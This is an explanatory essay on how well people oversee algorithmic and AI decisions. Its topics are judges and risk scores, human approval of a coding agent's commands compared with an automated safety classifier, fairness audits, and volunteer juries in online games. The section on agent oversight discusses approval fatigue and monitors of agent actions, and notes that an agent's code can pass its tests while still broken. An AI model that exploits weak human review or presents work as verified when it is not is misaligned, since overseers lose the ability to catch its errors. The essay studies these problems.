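Additional information can also mislead. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi say a judge may respond to three things: recorded facts that the software also uses; relevant facts that only the judge can see, such as remorse; and noise, such as a defendant's manner or the judge's own tiredness. They describe a study by Angelova and colleagues of 62 American judges, some of whom improved on an algorithm's recommendations while others did worse than the algorithm. The successful judges were less likely to release defendants when there were aggravating circumstances or charges of violence against an adult. The unsuccessful ones were more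 likely to jail defendants with an address in another state, although this does little to predict whether someone will misbehave before trial.

The first randomised trial of a risk score in court had a sample of 1,891. Judges who saw the tool's recommendation followed it 70% of the time, though they would presumably have reached many of the same decisions anyway. The trial found no significant difference in errors between judges who saw the recommendation and those who didn't. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also cite a meta-analysis of 22 observational studies, which found that risk tools slightly reduced both imprisonment and reoffending, but more than half of those studies had a serious risk of bias.

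Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that judges show little sign of relying too much on such tools, and they cite evidence from one study that the tools' influence declined over time. This may not be true of other reviewers. A judge has to decide each case and treats the score as one piece of advice, but an employee with a queue of proposed blocks can finish the day's work by approving all of them.

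### Approving one action after another

Live review, in which a person must decide before an action goes ahead, adds further difficulties. The reviewer may face both time pressure and complex tasks, and De-Arteaga and colleagues cite earlier findings that these make people rely too much on software. The reviewer may also have to stay alert through long runs of correct decisions. Short experiments can't measure that problem. The volunteers who checked face-recognition matches for Edakoth and colleagues, for example, saw too few pairs of photographs to get bored.

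AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks on their own, have made live review part of many programmers' daily work. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who regularly use such agents, most of them with at least seven years' programming experience. The developers oversaw agents in four ways:

- setting limits before giving the agent a task
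- working out a plan with it
- watching it work
- reviewing the finished code

The reviewers found it hard to check code they hadn't written, and some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. Dhanorkar and colleagues cite research showing that an agent's code can pass its tests and still not work properly, so reviewers who rely on tests alone will miss some errors.

Interviews can show how people review but not how many errors they catch. The interviewees were also expert users, and 12 of them worked at the same large technology company. Dhanorkar and colleagues expect other people to have more trouble.

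Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, was designed to ask for the user's approval before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how this leads to approval fatigue, in which people stop looking closely at what they approve. In August 2026, the company made "auto mode", in which software rather than the user checks the agent's actions, the default for most of its subscription plans. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users had been approving 97% of the requests.

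That figure proves little by itself because most requests are probably for safe, routine commands, as Anthropic acknowledges, and a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them too. A better test is to show people commands known to be dangerous. When Anthropic did this, testers stopped 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), according to Hyrax, a website for software developers. They stopped about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's classifier, the software that checks commands in auto mode, stopped 937 of the same commands (89%), and its hit rate didn't fall as sessions went on.

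By a simple count of errors, the testers' hit rate would rarely justify asking them. Since users refuse only about 3% of requests in everyday use, their false alarm rate can hardly be above 3%. If it is 3%, people are about 4.5 times as likely to refuse a dangerous command as a safe one, and their review reduces errors only if more than about 18% of commands are dangerous. (This is a rough estimate, because it combines a test with ordinary use.)

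But approving a dangerous command is much worse than refusing a safe one, since it may delete a company's database rather than waste a few minutes. If one dangerous command does as much harm as 1,000 needless refusals, the same inattentive reviewer is worth having even when only one command in 4,500 is dangerous. The testers' poor results therefore show that people were a much weaker safeguard than the available software, not that approval requests are useless. Anthropic has a commercial interest in that conclusion, since its agent gets more done when it doesn't have to wait for approval, but that interest is unlikely to explain a gap between 14% and 89% on the same commands.

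### Do any remedies work?

An obvious remedy for anchoring is to have people decide before they see the software's answer. Green and Chen tested this in 2019 in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, with 1,156 online workers who assessed defendants and 732 who assessed borrowers. One group saw a risk tool's prediction from the start. Another made an estimate first, then saw the prediction and could revise their answer. A third saw the prediction from the start and learned after each answer what the defendant or borrower had done.

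Green and Chen scored each answer as 1 minus the squared difference between the estimated probability and the outcome. The outcome was 1 if the defendant broke the terms of release or the borrower defaulted, and 0 otherwise. A perfect forecaster would score 1, and someone who always answered 50% would score 0.75. The last row of the table is calculated from the share of bad outcomes in the sample (about 32% for defendants and 26% for borrowers) and is not a result from the experiment.

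| Condition | Defendants | Borrowers |
|---|---|---|
| People without the tool | 0.750 | 0.757 |
| People shown the tool's prediction | 0.774 | 0.802 |
| People who estimated first, then saw it | 0.782 | 0.813 |
| People shown it, with feedback on outcomes | 0.751 | 0.779 |
| The tool alone | 0.803 | 0.823 |
| Answering 30% every time | 0.781 | 0.806 |

People did slightly better when they made their own estimate before seeing the tool's prediction. Green and Chen measure the benefit of the prediction as a share of the gap between unaided people and the tool. Seeing the prediction from the start closed 46% of the gap for defendants and 68% for borrowers, and estimating first raised these figures to 60% and 82%. The gap was small, however. Someone who read nothing and answered 30% every time would have done better than the workers who saw the prediction from the start, and for defendants would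 have done about as well as those who estimated first.

Part of the benefit also seems to have come from learning rather than from avoiding the anchor. The workers who estimated first made better initial estimates than people who never saw the tool (0.772 against 0.750 for defendants), probably because they had learned from its earlier predictions what a sensible answer looked like. A reviewer who already knew the job might gain less. Estimating first also didn't help people recognise the tool's errors. Workers couldn't judge how accurate the tool was under any of the conditions, and they relied on it more where it performed better in only one case, when borrowers' scores came with explanations.

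Another common proposal is to train reviewers on cases with known answers. Green and Chen tested a simple version by giving workers feedback, and it made their estimates worse. After the first answer, many workers moved towards estimates of 0% or 100%, apparently because every outcome they learned was a plain yes or no. Lin and colleagues found that feedback raised accuracy from 60% to 83% in the data on violent crime. Different scoring methods may explain part of the difference. Lin and colleagues counted only whether an estimate fell on the right side of 50%, so moving from 80% to 100% did not affect a worker's score, whereas Green and Chen's method penalised overconfidence. Lin and colleagues' workers also had no tool to show them that reoffending was rare, so they had more to learn from the outcomes.

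Neither experiment taught people how the software tends to go wrong. Training could do this by showing call workers a few scores distorted by missing records, but its value would still depend on whether they could look at the records.

The evidence on whether explanations help is mixed. Green and Chen told some workers which facts had raised or lowered a prediction, but this did not significantly change their accuracy. In their 2024 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues also found no significant effect from giving explanations or stating the AI's confidence. In their 2026 update, they found that AI improved people's performance more when it came with an explanation, but they measured improvement against people working alone. Explanations could produce that result by persuading people to accept good advice, without helping them reject bad advice.

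De-Arteaga and colleagues mention earlier evidence that people show less automation bias when they have to answer for their decisions. An employer can hold reviewers accountable more easily than the organiser of a volunteer panel.

The remaining proposal is to give reviewers fewer cases and choose the ones that matter most. A rough estimate from Anthropic's figures is that less fatigue alone could have helped the testers stop about 179 dangerous commands instead of 143, if they had kept up their early hit rate of about 17%. That is still far fewer than the classifier's 937.

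Giving people only the cases, or parts of cases, that suit them might achieve more, though the evidence is thin. In their 2024 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found only three experiments that assigned separate parts of a task to people and AI in advance. The combination did slightly better than either alone (g = 0.22), but the margin of error ran from −0.42 to 0.87. The 2026 update also found better results where people and AI divided the work, but those experiments may have differed from the others in other ways too.

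Hyrax reports that Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, compared with 3% of its individual requests, and infers that they read plans carefully and click through the rest. Users can reject a sound plan because they prefer a different one, so the 39% doesn't measure how often they catch mistakes. Still, reviewing a plan is a better use of their attention than reviewing fifty separate commands, because they may not recognise a dangerous command but usually know what they wanted the agent to do.

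## Can a non-expert tell whether a decision is unfair?

Most of the reviewers described so far were looking for mistakes of fact or prediction, such as a detour mistaken for fraud. Reviewers may also object that a decision is unfair, which can mean several things. The company may have wronged one driver by blocking their account for a detour around a closed bridge. It may have treated similar cases differently, blocking one driver for four long detours but only warning another for the same four. Or its software may disadvantage a whole group, for example by blocking recent immigrants more often than other drivers with similar records.

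Different complaints of unfairness need different evidence. A reviewer can judge from a driver's file whether the company wronged that driver. To compare how the company treated two drivers, the reviewer needs both files and an opinion on which differences between them matter. To find out whether a group is at a disadvantage, someone has to count decisions, usually many.

### Why a few cases can't reveal a group's disadvantage

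Suppose a lender's software approves 60% of applicants from one group and 45% from another, and a volunteer reads ten applications from each. On average the volunteer will see a difference of 15 percentage points, but samples this small vary widely by chance. The standard error measures how far the observed difference typically strays from the true one. With n applications from each group, it is:

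standard error = √(0.60 × 0.40/n + 0.45 × 0.55/n)

| Applications read from each group | Standard error | True difference divided by standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22 points | 0.7 |
| 100 | 7 points | 2.1 |
| 1,000 | 2.2 points | 6.8 |

With ten applications from each group, the standard error is larger than the difference in approval rates. In about a third of such samples, the disadvantaged group would have at least as many approvals as the other. With a thousand from each, this would happen very rarely.

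The problem is that reviewers see too few files, so reading each one more carefully doesn't help. A panel that heard ten cases a month from each group would need more than eight years to reach a thousand from each. If those cases were appeals, they would also be a poor sample of all decisions, since people who are approved don't appeal.

Even a thousand cases can't show whether a gap in approval rates between two groups is unfair, because standards of fairness can conflict. If 60% of the first group would repay a loan and 45% of the second, software that predicted repayment perfectly would approve exactly those people. It would satisfy equality of opportunity, which requires that people who qualify have the same chance of approval whichever group they belong to. It would violate demographic parity, which requires the same approval rate for both groups. To reach parity, the lender would have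 to refuse some people who would repay or approve some who wouldn't.

Researchers have proposed more than fifty measures of this kind, many of them incompatible. *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias* (Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls the choice among them a value judgement. One common measure, the impact ratio, divides a group's approval rate by that of the most favoured group. Here it is 45/60, or 0.75. A value below 0.8 typically counts as a sign of discrimination, so even the perfect software would fail this test.

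### Can people read the statistics?

If reviewers can't see a group's disadvantage in individual files, an organisation could count the outcomes for each group and show them the results. Verheyden and colleagues tried this with 35 human resources employees and 35 job seekers, all paid online participants. They built a dashboard for an algorithm that suggests vacancies to job seekers, using invented data to which they had added biases by age, gender and language fluency. Participants chose an attribute, such as age, and named the group that fared worst.

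Of the 70 participants, 42 named the right group. Another 14 gave unclear answers, typically "gender" instead of "women", and four clearly named a wrong group. The human resources employees did no better than the job seekers.

These results are encouraging, but the dashboard calculated the scores and displayed the three worst-off groups on its main page, so participants only had to read the answer. They understood the measures poorly. Their median result on a test of how the scores worked was 40% before they used the dashboard and 43% afterwards, and neither set of results predicted who would name the right group. Participants who spent longer on the task did better.

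People also judged their own understanding of the dashboard poorly. How well they thought they understood it depended more on their familiarity with such statistics than on their test results. This matters more for deciding what to do about the worst-off group than for identifying it, because that decision may involve trading one measure against another. Verheyden and colleagues therefore recommend checking comprehension briefly during the work and treating a first session's findings as preliminary.

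### What professionals did with discriminatory advice

Recognising unfairness is only useful if the reviewer then acts on it. The largest experiment on this question tested professionals, so its results may not hold for volunteers. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 people working in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany for *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre.

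The researchers first had 528 members of the public act as applicants. They added up numbers for five minutes and played a game in which they received a loan and decided how much to repay. The researchers used the results to train software that predicted who would do well. A "generic" version used gender and nationality along with age, education, income and an interview score. It gave men much better grades than women, and Germans somewhat better grades than Italians. A "fair" version left out gender and nationality.

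Each professional then saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to. One group worked without software, another saw the fair version's grades and a third saw the generic version's. The researchers warned the third group that relying on the grades might lead them to discriminate. The professionals' pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants did at the sums or how much that applicant repaid.

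Even when the software graded one applicant two steps above the other, the professionals picked that applicant only about 55% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. They relied on the software too little for this to be automation bias, but they followed the discriminatory version as much as the fair one. In their full report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), Gaudeul and colleagues add that people who used the discriminatory version rated it no less fair than users of the fair version rated theirs.

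The advice still influenced who got chosen. Without software, the professionals favoured women over men and Germans over Italians. With the fair version, the preference for women disappeared but the one for Germans did not. The discriminatory version shifted choices towards men, against the professionals' own preference, and strengthened their preference for Germans. The two publications differ on the size of the shift towards men. The 2024 paper describes a reversal into discrimination against women, while the full report describes a smaller bias against men overall and a reversal among male professionals.

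It is unclear why the professionals didn't resist the discriminatory advice more. The researchers had told them about the bias, so they didn't need to detect it themselves. But they had a financial reason to follow the advice. Bankers who saw the discriminatory grades earned about 110 points with their own choices and would have earned about 120 by following the software. In later interviews with 13 participants, people tended to put their company's interests ahead of their own idea of fairness.

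Volunteers have no employer's interests to put first, which might make it easier for them to reject unfair advice. But the professionals also tended to prefer applicants of their own nationality, and volunteers could well have similar preferences. The professionals' preferences affected their choices about equally whether they used the fair software, the discriminatory software or none, so a fair recommendation doesn't ensure a fair final decision.

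### Do explanations reveal unfair reasons?

The professionals were warned, but reviewers usually have to work out for themselves whether a system is biased. One proposal is to show them which facts influenced each decision. Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2024) tested this in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* with an AI that predicted people's occupations from short biographies.

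In Gallaga's *When Should Humans Override AI?*, an article from the University of Texas, participants were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override the AI when the explanation highlighted gender than when it highlighted something job-relevant. They suspected gender bias, but these overrides were no more accurate than the others. The explanations that highlighted gender made people more willing to override without making them better at telling wrong predictions from right ones.

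Schoeffer and colleagues found that explanations that seemed relevant to the job led people to accept errors that matched stereotypes. For example, software might read a female surgeon's biography and predict "nurse". If the explanation highlights the word "she", a reader may become suspicious. If it highlights "caring" and "patients", the prediction looks reasonable, even if the software relies on "caring" mainly because it appears more often in women's biographies. Deleting "she" from the data would make the bias harder to notice without removing it. Schoeffer and colleagues conclude that such explanations are not a reliable way to make outcomes fairer.

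A more direct approach is to tell reviewers how biased the system is overall. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 48 online workers, who decided whether to grant parole. Each worker made 8 decisions alone, 16 with an AI's advice, and 32 with both the advice and a chart of the AI's ethnic bias. The profiles came from the Florida records behind the COMPAS studies, altered so that reoffending was equally common in every group. The AI's advice and the charts were simulated.

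For each worker, Daish and colleagues measured the gap between accuracy for Black candidates and accuracy for white candidates, ignoring which was higher. The average gap fell from 27 points to 17 with advice, and to 11 with both advice and the chart. They conclude that the explanations made decisions fairer.

Chance probably explains most of this fall, just as it can mislead a volunteer with ten loan files. A gap measured without regard to direction is usually above zero, even for an unbiased person, and it tends to be larger when there are fewer decisions. The workers were right about 60% of the time. Someone with that accuracy, and equally accurate about everybody, would show average gaps of about 27, 19 and 14 points over 8, 16 and 32 decisions, so chance alone could produce most of the improvement. Daish and colleagues report that their earlier simulation found no significant effect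 from the different numbers of decisions, but that is hard to reconcile with this calculation. A fair test would give each worker the same number of decisions in every condition.

### What members of the public notice

People without training may still be good at anticipating whom a system could harm. In *Beyond Bias Detection* (Jackson, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), 110 members of the public assessed 13 systems of the kind governments use, each judging up to three. They took part online, after watching a short video on AI bias and correctly answering two questions about it. They read descriptions of the systems and saw no actual decisions, so the study tested whether they could foresee harm rather than detect it.

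Participants rated how risky a mistake by each system would be, from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high). Jackson and colleagues compared these ratings with their own "expert" severity scores. The table shows six of the systems.

| System | Researchers' severity score | Public's average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting immigration fraud | 5 | 4.34 |
| Allocating housing funds | 5 | 3.86 |
| Monitoring urban air quality | 4 | 3.61 |
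| Monitoring student performance | 2 | 3.22 |
| Managing renewable energy production | 2 | 3.13 |
| Evaluating educational content | 1 | 4.00 |

The two sets of scores were only weakly related. Each extra point of severity went with a rise of only 0.14 in the public's rating, or about half a point between the least and the most severe systems. The clearest disagreement was over software that evaluates teaching materials, which the researchers considered unlikely to cause direct harm but the public rated among the riskiest. The public wasn't obviously wrong, since bad teaching materials could affect every pupil in a school system.

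Participants also selected the groups each system might harm. In 81.5% of responses, they included at least one group the researchers had listed, but this is a lenient test because they could select several. On average, they selected about half of the listed groups. They usually recognised risks to ethnic minorities and people from other countries, but often missed risks related to age, gender or being a parent.

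Jackson and colleagues also asked participants which group developers should focus on most to limit bias. Participants mentioned veterans and parents more often as possible victims than as priorities, but poorer people more often as priorities. The researchers interpret this as a gap between noticing bias and knowing what to do about it.

There is little evidence of a gap between the groups people name as possible victims and the group they would prioritise. The comparison used standardised residuals, which show how far each count differs from what would be expected if the two questions produced the same pattern of answers. Statisticians usually pay attention to residuals above 2 or below -2, and the largest reported here was about 1.5 in size. The questions also differed, since people could name many groups as possible victims but only one as the priority. Someone might understand that a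 housing algorithm could harm veterans and still think that poverty matters more.

### When disagreement is about values

That participant would be setting a priority, and better data couldn't correct it. The same is true of two people who both know the lender approves 60% of one group and 45% of the other. One may think it fair to approve everyone who is likely to repay. The other may think the groups' different repayment rates result from past discrimination, and that the lender shouldn't pass it on.

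Most of Jackson and colleagues' participants leaned towards the second view. About 79% agreed that algorithms should take people's backgrounds into account to address past inequalities, and 74% rejected the idea that AI should rely only on objective data to be fair. The instructions may have encouraged these answers, because they included a worked example about a social worker who helps disadvantaged people. By the participants' standard, the Joint Research Centre's "fair" software might not be fair, because its designers left out gender and nationality to make it so.

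Who sits on a panel can greatly affect its judgments. In Jackson and colleagues' study, the system being judged explained about 11% of the variation in risk ratings, and stable differences between people explained about another 33%. Some participants saw more risk than others whatever the system. Age, gender, income and minority status did not reliably predict which participants did this, although a study of this size could easily miss modest effects. A panel balanced by age and gender might therefore still lean towards high or low risk ratings.

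When reviewers agree on all the facts but reach different verdicts, averaging their votes produces a compromise between their standards that may not match anyone's actual standard.

### What users find by pooling examples

People who use a system every day can sometimes collect evidence that a single reviewer lacks. They notice something odd, form a theory about it and test it together, a practice that Jackson and colleagues credit Shen and colleagues with naming "everyday algorithm auditing". Users have found serious flaws in search engines, review sites and translation software this way. In 2021 Twitter invited the public to look for biases in the software that cropped users' pictures.

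A simple test is to submit the same application twice under two different names. Suppose the second name does worse in 10% of such pairs and better in 2%. Someone who tries five pairs has a 53% chance of seeing no difference. If a hundred people each try five and share the results, they will have about 50 pairs in which the second name did worse and 10 in which it did better. If the names didn't matter, a split that uneven would almost never happen by chance.

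Comparing pairs of cases works only if people also report the pairs that showed no difference or went the other way. When users post only the striking cases, their collection can show that a problem exists but not how common it is. A forum with 150 complaints from immigrant drivers and 50 from others might reflect biased software, or immigrant drivers might just use the forum more.

Software can make this kind of audit easier. A tool called IndieLabel shows where a user's opinions of online comments differ from the scores given by Perspective API, a system that rates how toxic comments are. The user can then send examples and notes to the developer. Seventeen people without technical training tried the tool. According to Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), they found the same sorts of problems as experts had in earlier audits, along with others they knew from their own communities.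 An audit of several topics took about half an hour.

Developers still have to act on users' reports. *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* (2022), based on interviews and design sessions with people who run audits involving users at companies, describes difficulties in recruiting suitable users, motivating and guiding them, and turning their reports into changes. For example, a user may be right that a comment "isn't toxic where I come from", but an engineer reading that report may not know what to change.

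### Learning from someone who can't define unfairness

Computer scientists have studied a version of this problem mathematically. They imagine an auditor who can point to two people whom a system has treated unfairly but can't state the general rule. The system is meant to learn the rule from the auditor's objections.

The usual starting point is individual fairness, the principle that a system should treat similar people similarly. If p(x) is the probability that the system approves person x, then for any two people x and y:

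|p(x) − p(y)| ≤ d(x, y)

Here d(x, y) measures how different the two people are in ways that ought to matter. If they are alike in every relevant way, d is zero and they must have the same chance of approval. Nobody can write down d, but an auditor may still recognise when the gap between two people's chances is too large.

Suppose the auditor thinks an extra year of driving experience justifies some difference in the chance of approval, between 0 and 20 percentage points, but can't say how much. The system tries a difference of 10 points between two drivers one year apart, and the auditor objects. It then tries 5 points, and the auditor accepts. The limit must lie between 5 and 10, so the system tries 7.5. Each answer halves the remaining range, so ten answers narrow it to about 0.02 points.

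Real cases involve many characteristics. *Online Learning with an Unknown Fairness Metric* (Gillen, Jung and colleagues, 2018) assumes that d is a weighted combination of differences in these characteristics, with weights the system doesn't know. The auditor identifies violations but doesn't say how serious they are. The paper proves that the number of violations need grow only logarithmically with the number of rounds of decisions, so most of the unfairness comes early. *Metric-Free Individual Fairness in Online Learning* (Bechavod, Jung and Wu, 2020) drops the assumption about the form of d. Its auditor reviews each round and tries to point out one unfairly treated pair. Violations can then accumulate faster than in the earlier paper, but the average number per round still falls towards zero.

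Another approach is to collect the comparisons before training. In *An Algorithmic Framework for Fairness Elicitation* (2021), Jung, Kearns and colleagues let people say that two applicants should be treated equally, or that one should be treated at least as well as the other. Their algorithm then looks for the most accurate model that is consistent with these judgements.

This approach partly suits non-experts, because comparing two people takes no knowledge of statistics. But its guarantees depend on the auditor applying a consistent standard, and Balagopalan and colleagues found that people's answers can change with the wording of the question. If auditors apply different standards, somebody has to decide whose objections the system should learn from.

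Comparisons between individuals may also miss a disadvantage that affects a whole group. An auditor might accept that applicants with lower incomes should have a lower chance of a loan, and so object to no pair of decisions. If one group has lower incomes than another, the software could satisfy this auditor and still approve 45% of the lower-income group and 60% of the other.

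## What happened when online communities let volunteers judge cases?

Most of the experiments described so far were short and used paid participants. Some websites and games have had unpaid users judge real cases for years, an arrangement called volunteer adjudication. These users gave many millions of verdicts, but the operators seldom checked how many were right.

Slashdot, a technology news site, had an early form of volunteer review. Some users moderated comments up or down, and the site invited others to mark whether the moderators had acted fairly. This "meta-moderation" was a review of decisions made by people, not machines. In most of the larger schemes that followed, volunteers also judged people, so automation bias isn't a risk, though volunteers may trust an accuser too much.

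### The League of Legends Tribunal

League of Legends is an online game in which two teams of five, mostly strangers, fight each other. Players complained so often about insults and sabotage that the game's maker, Riot Games, set up a jury system called the Tribunal in May 2011.

After a match, players could report each other for offences such as verbal abuse or "intentional feeding" (deliberately letting the enemy kill one's character). A player came before the Tribunal after hundreds of reports over dozens of matches, according to *STFU NOOB! Predicting Crowdsourced Decisions on Toxic Behavior in Online Games* (Blackburn and Kwak, 2014). Riot then combined up to five randomly chosen reported matches into one case.

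The jurors were other players with an account in the same region. For each match they saw the result, the scoreboard, the whole chat log and the accusers' comments, but not the players' names. They could vote to punish, vote to pardon or skip the case. Kou and Gui add in *When Code Governs Community* that jurors couldn't confer within the Tribunal and that the majority decided. When jurors voted to punish, Riot suspended the player's account and sent the player a link to the case. To discourage careless clicking, it also limited how many cases a juror could judge in a day and set a minimum time for each.

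Riot didn't disclose how many votes a case needed. Blackburn and Kwak estimate about 188 by dividing 105 million votes by 560,000 punished players, but this leaves out the players whom jurors pardoned. Blackburn and Kwak's own dataset of 1.46 million cases from three regions suggests an average closer to 70. Both figures are far larger than the five drivers on each Uber panel.

At first, jurors who voted with the majority earned five points of the game's currency, worth about two cents. Riot later dropped the payment but kept scoring jurors. A vote was "correct" if it matched the majority, and Riot ranked jurors by how many cases they had judged and how often they were "correct".

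The best outside check on the verdicts comes from Riot's staff. Jeffrey Lin, who worked on the Tribunal, said in 2013 that staff and jurors agreed about 80% of the time and that staff were less lenient. If that rate held for all 1.46 million cases, staff would have decided about 290,000 of them differently, mostly by punishing players the jurors had pardoned.

Ehrett reports in *Judge Not, Lest Ye Be Judged?* that Tribunal jurors leaned towards punishment, but jurors can punish more often than they pardon and still be milder than the company. Leaning towards punishment isn't evidence of bias either, because a player who has been reported hundreds of times is more likely than most to have done something wrong. Showing bias would require finding out how often jurors punished players who didn't deserve it.

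Riot once let the community reconsider a verdict in public. A punished player agreed to an open discussion on the game's forum, where other players could vote to lift the suspension. If they upheld it, the player had to write an apology to every teammate from the matches in the case. Of 6,961 votes, 5,813 (84%) were for punishment. This was a kind of appeal, but the voters came from the same community as the jurors, so the vote couldn't reveal any error that most players shared.

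### Predicting the jurors, then replacing them

Blackburn and Kwak tested whether software could predict the Tribunal's verdicts. They trained a classifier on the chat logs, reports and scoreboards, and measured its performance by AUC, the chance that it gives a higher score to a randomly chosen punished case than to a randomly chosen pardoned one. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking would give 1. The classifier's AUC was 0.80 overall. It was 0.88 for identifying cases that jurors had pardoned by an overwhelming majority, but only 0.75 for those they had voted overwhelmingly to punish.

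The most useful predictors of the jurors' verdicts were how unpleasant the accused player's chat messages were and how many teammates had reported the player for verbal abuse. Jurors may have partly followed the accusers, whose comments they could read. But worse behaviour also attracts more reports, so the prediction doesn't show whether the behaviour or the accusers influenced jurors more.

Blackburn and Kwak's results don't show that their classifier could replace the jurors "with no real sacrifice in accuracy", as they conclude. They compare its AUC of 0.80 with the 80% agreement between jurors and staff, but AUC measures ranking, not the share of correct verdicts, and the classifier was predicting the jurors' verdicts, not the staff's. Even if it matched 80% of the jurors' verdicts, and its mismatches were unrelated to the cases on which jurors and staff differed, it would agree with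 the staff only 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2).

In spring 2014 Riot closed the Tribunal for what it called maintenance, and used software to punish players instead. It switched mainly because the Tribunal had to wait for reports and votes to build up, whereas the new system could restrict a player's chat or ban the player within hours. Riot said it had used past Tribunal verdicts to help the software recognise bad behaviour for one kind of penalty.

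Many players disliked the change. Kou and Gui read 159 forum threads written after it, and in 117 of them players asked for human judging to return. Some argued that the software reacted to words regardless of context. Others said they now learned less about how the system worked, or that the system was easy to cheat. A player who sabotaged matches silently might escape punishment, while a group of friends could together report an innocent player.

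These threads are not a representative sample of players' opinions, because Kou and Gui found them by searching for the word "Tribunal", which people who missed the Tribunal were especially likely to use. Players had also criticised the jurors while the Tribunal was running, sometimes calling them too stupid or too eager to punish. Nobody on either side could say how often jurors or software punished innocent players.

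Ehrett defends the Tribunal for a different reason, arguing that judging others taught the jurors how to behave. He also thinks players understand their own unwritten rules better than a company does. Riot once suspended a player for using a character called Nunu in an unorthodox way, then backed down after other players protested. The second argument for volunteers is fair when a decision depends on a community's norms, but weaker when the question is whether somebody was running a hidden program.

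### Counter-Strike's Overwatch

In Counter-Strike: Global Offensive, a shooting game made by Valve, some players cheated with aimbots, which aim for them, or wallhacks, which reveal opponents behind walls. Through a system called Overwatch, Valve sent anonymous recordings of reported matches to experienced players, who judged whether the suspect was cheating. From June 2015, Valve rewarded accurate verdicts with experience points, according to csdb.gg's *Is CS2 Anti-Cheat Better Than CS:GO's?*.

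At first these volunteers judged cases that other players had reported. Then Valve built VACnet, software that looks for suspected cheaters by analysing how people play. PC Gamer's *Valve has 1,700 CPUs working non-stop to bust CS:GO cheaters* describes how VACnet worked in 2018, based on a talk by the Valve programmer John McDonald.

For each shot, VACnet recorded how the player's aim moved from half a second before firing to a quarter of a second after, along with details such as the weapon, the distance and whether the shot hit. It then used 140 shots from eight rounds of play to estimate how likely human jurors were to convict the player. VACnet sent strong suspects to Overwatch, where volunteers decided whether to convict them. Their verdicts became new training data for VACnet.

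This was live review of cases flagged by a machine, in the form Baum and Laux call a gate, since the players VACnet flagged kept playing unless the jurors convicted them. The arrangement also let a limited number of volunteers cover about 600,000 matches a day, each with ten players. Jurors could not have watched all six million daily performances, but VACnet could screen them all and pass on the most suspicious.

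### Why a conviction rate is not an accuracy rate

McDonald said that jurors convicted in 80 to 95% of the cases VACnet sent them and 15 to 30% of the cases from player reports. The low rate for player reports suggests that jurors didn't simply believe accusations, and the high rate for VACnet shows that it was good at finding players whom jurors would convict. Neither figure shows how many of the convicted players had cheated.

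Suppose VACnet sends jurors 1,000 cases and they convict 820 players. If 800 of the suspects are cheaters, the jurors might convict all of them and 20 of the 200 honest players, so about 2% of the convictions would be wrong. But if only 600 are cheaters, the jurors might convict all of them and 220 of the 400 honest players. About 27% of the convictions would then be wrong, even with the same 82% conviction rate.

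The larger number of mistakes is possible because the honest players VACnet selects are those who look most like cheaters to a typical juror. Both the software and the jury could mistake an honest player with exceptionally quick and accurate aim for a cheater. Similarly, the false matches that face recognition software produces at strict settings are harder for people to spot.

A conviction rate also leaves out cheaters who never reach the jury. If VACnet reported only the most blatant aimbots, jurors might convict every suspect while subtler cheaters kept playing. McDonald acknowledged that subtle cheats were still hard to catch. He said Valve had started with aimbots because each shot gives the software a clear moment to examine.

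The conviction rate also changed over time. It came close to 100% when Valve had just retrained VACnet to recognise a new cheat, then fell as cheaters adapted. In one newly covered game mode it was 99% for a while. According to the summary of McDonald's talk in GDC Vault's *Robocalypse Now*, VACnet could learn to recognise new cheats within hours, and some kinds of cheating had fallen a hundredfold. That fall would be a better sign of success than any conviction rate, provided that Valve didn't measure cheating by the number of convictions.

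### How software inherits a jury's mistakes

VACnet's training data contained jurors' opinions about who had cheated, which could be wrong. If jurors wrongly convicted 60% of honest players who turn unusually fast before they shoot, software that predicted the jurors perfectly would give such players a 60% chance of conviction. If that were enough to send them to Overwatch, jurors would see more of them, convict 60% again and add more wrong verdicts to the training data, while the software's predictions continued to look excellent.

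The same thing can happen with guilty players. If jurors can't spot a cautious wallhack user, they will acquit, and the software will learn to treat this style of play as innocent.

Valve reduced one version of this problem by continuing to send jurors cases from player reports. As McDonald pointed out, jurors could then recognise a new cheat that VACnet had never flagged, and their verdicts would train VACnet to detect it. This works for cheats that the software misses but people notice, but more verdicts of the same kind won't help when the jurors are wrong too.

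Valve could have gotten better evidence from its older system, VAC, which detects known cheating programs on a player's computer. It could have slipped recordings of players caught by VAC into the jurors' queue to measure how often jurors recognized cheaters. It could also have used recordings of professionals playing on supervised computers to measure how often jurors wrongly judged a player to be cheating. csdb.gg reports that Valve has never published detection rates or false positive figures for the game.

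### A program joins the jury

One volunteer, a teenage player known as 2Eggs, trained a program called HestiaNet on past cases and used it to judge Overwatch recordings. According to Rock Paper Shotgun's *Teenager identifies over 14,000 CS:GO cheaters with homebrewed AI*, which retells a report by another site, HestiaNet reviewed 14,782 cases in two years. Of these, 14,515 (98%) ended in a ban "for one reason or another".

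Rock Paper Shotgun doubts the figure, with good reason. If 98% of all the suspects had been guilty, HestiaNet could have done as well by voting to convict every time. Such a high share is unlikely, since Valve's figures show that jurors had acquitted most players reported by other players. The count may include only suspects that HestiaNet voted to convict, or it may include players whom Valve later banned for something else.

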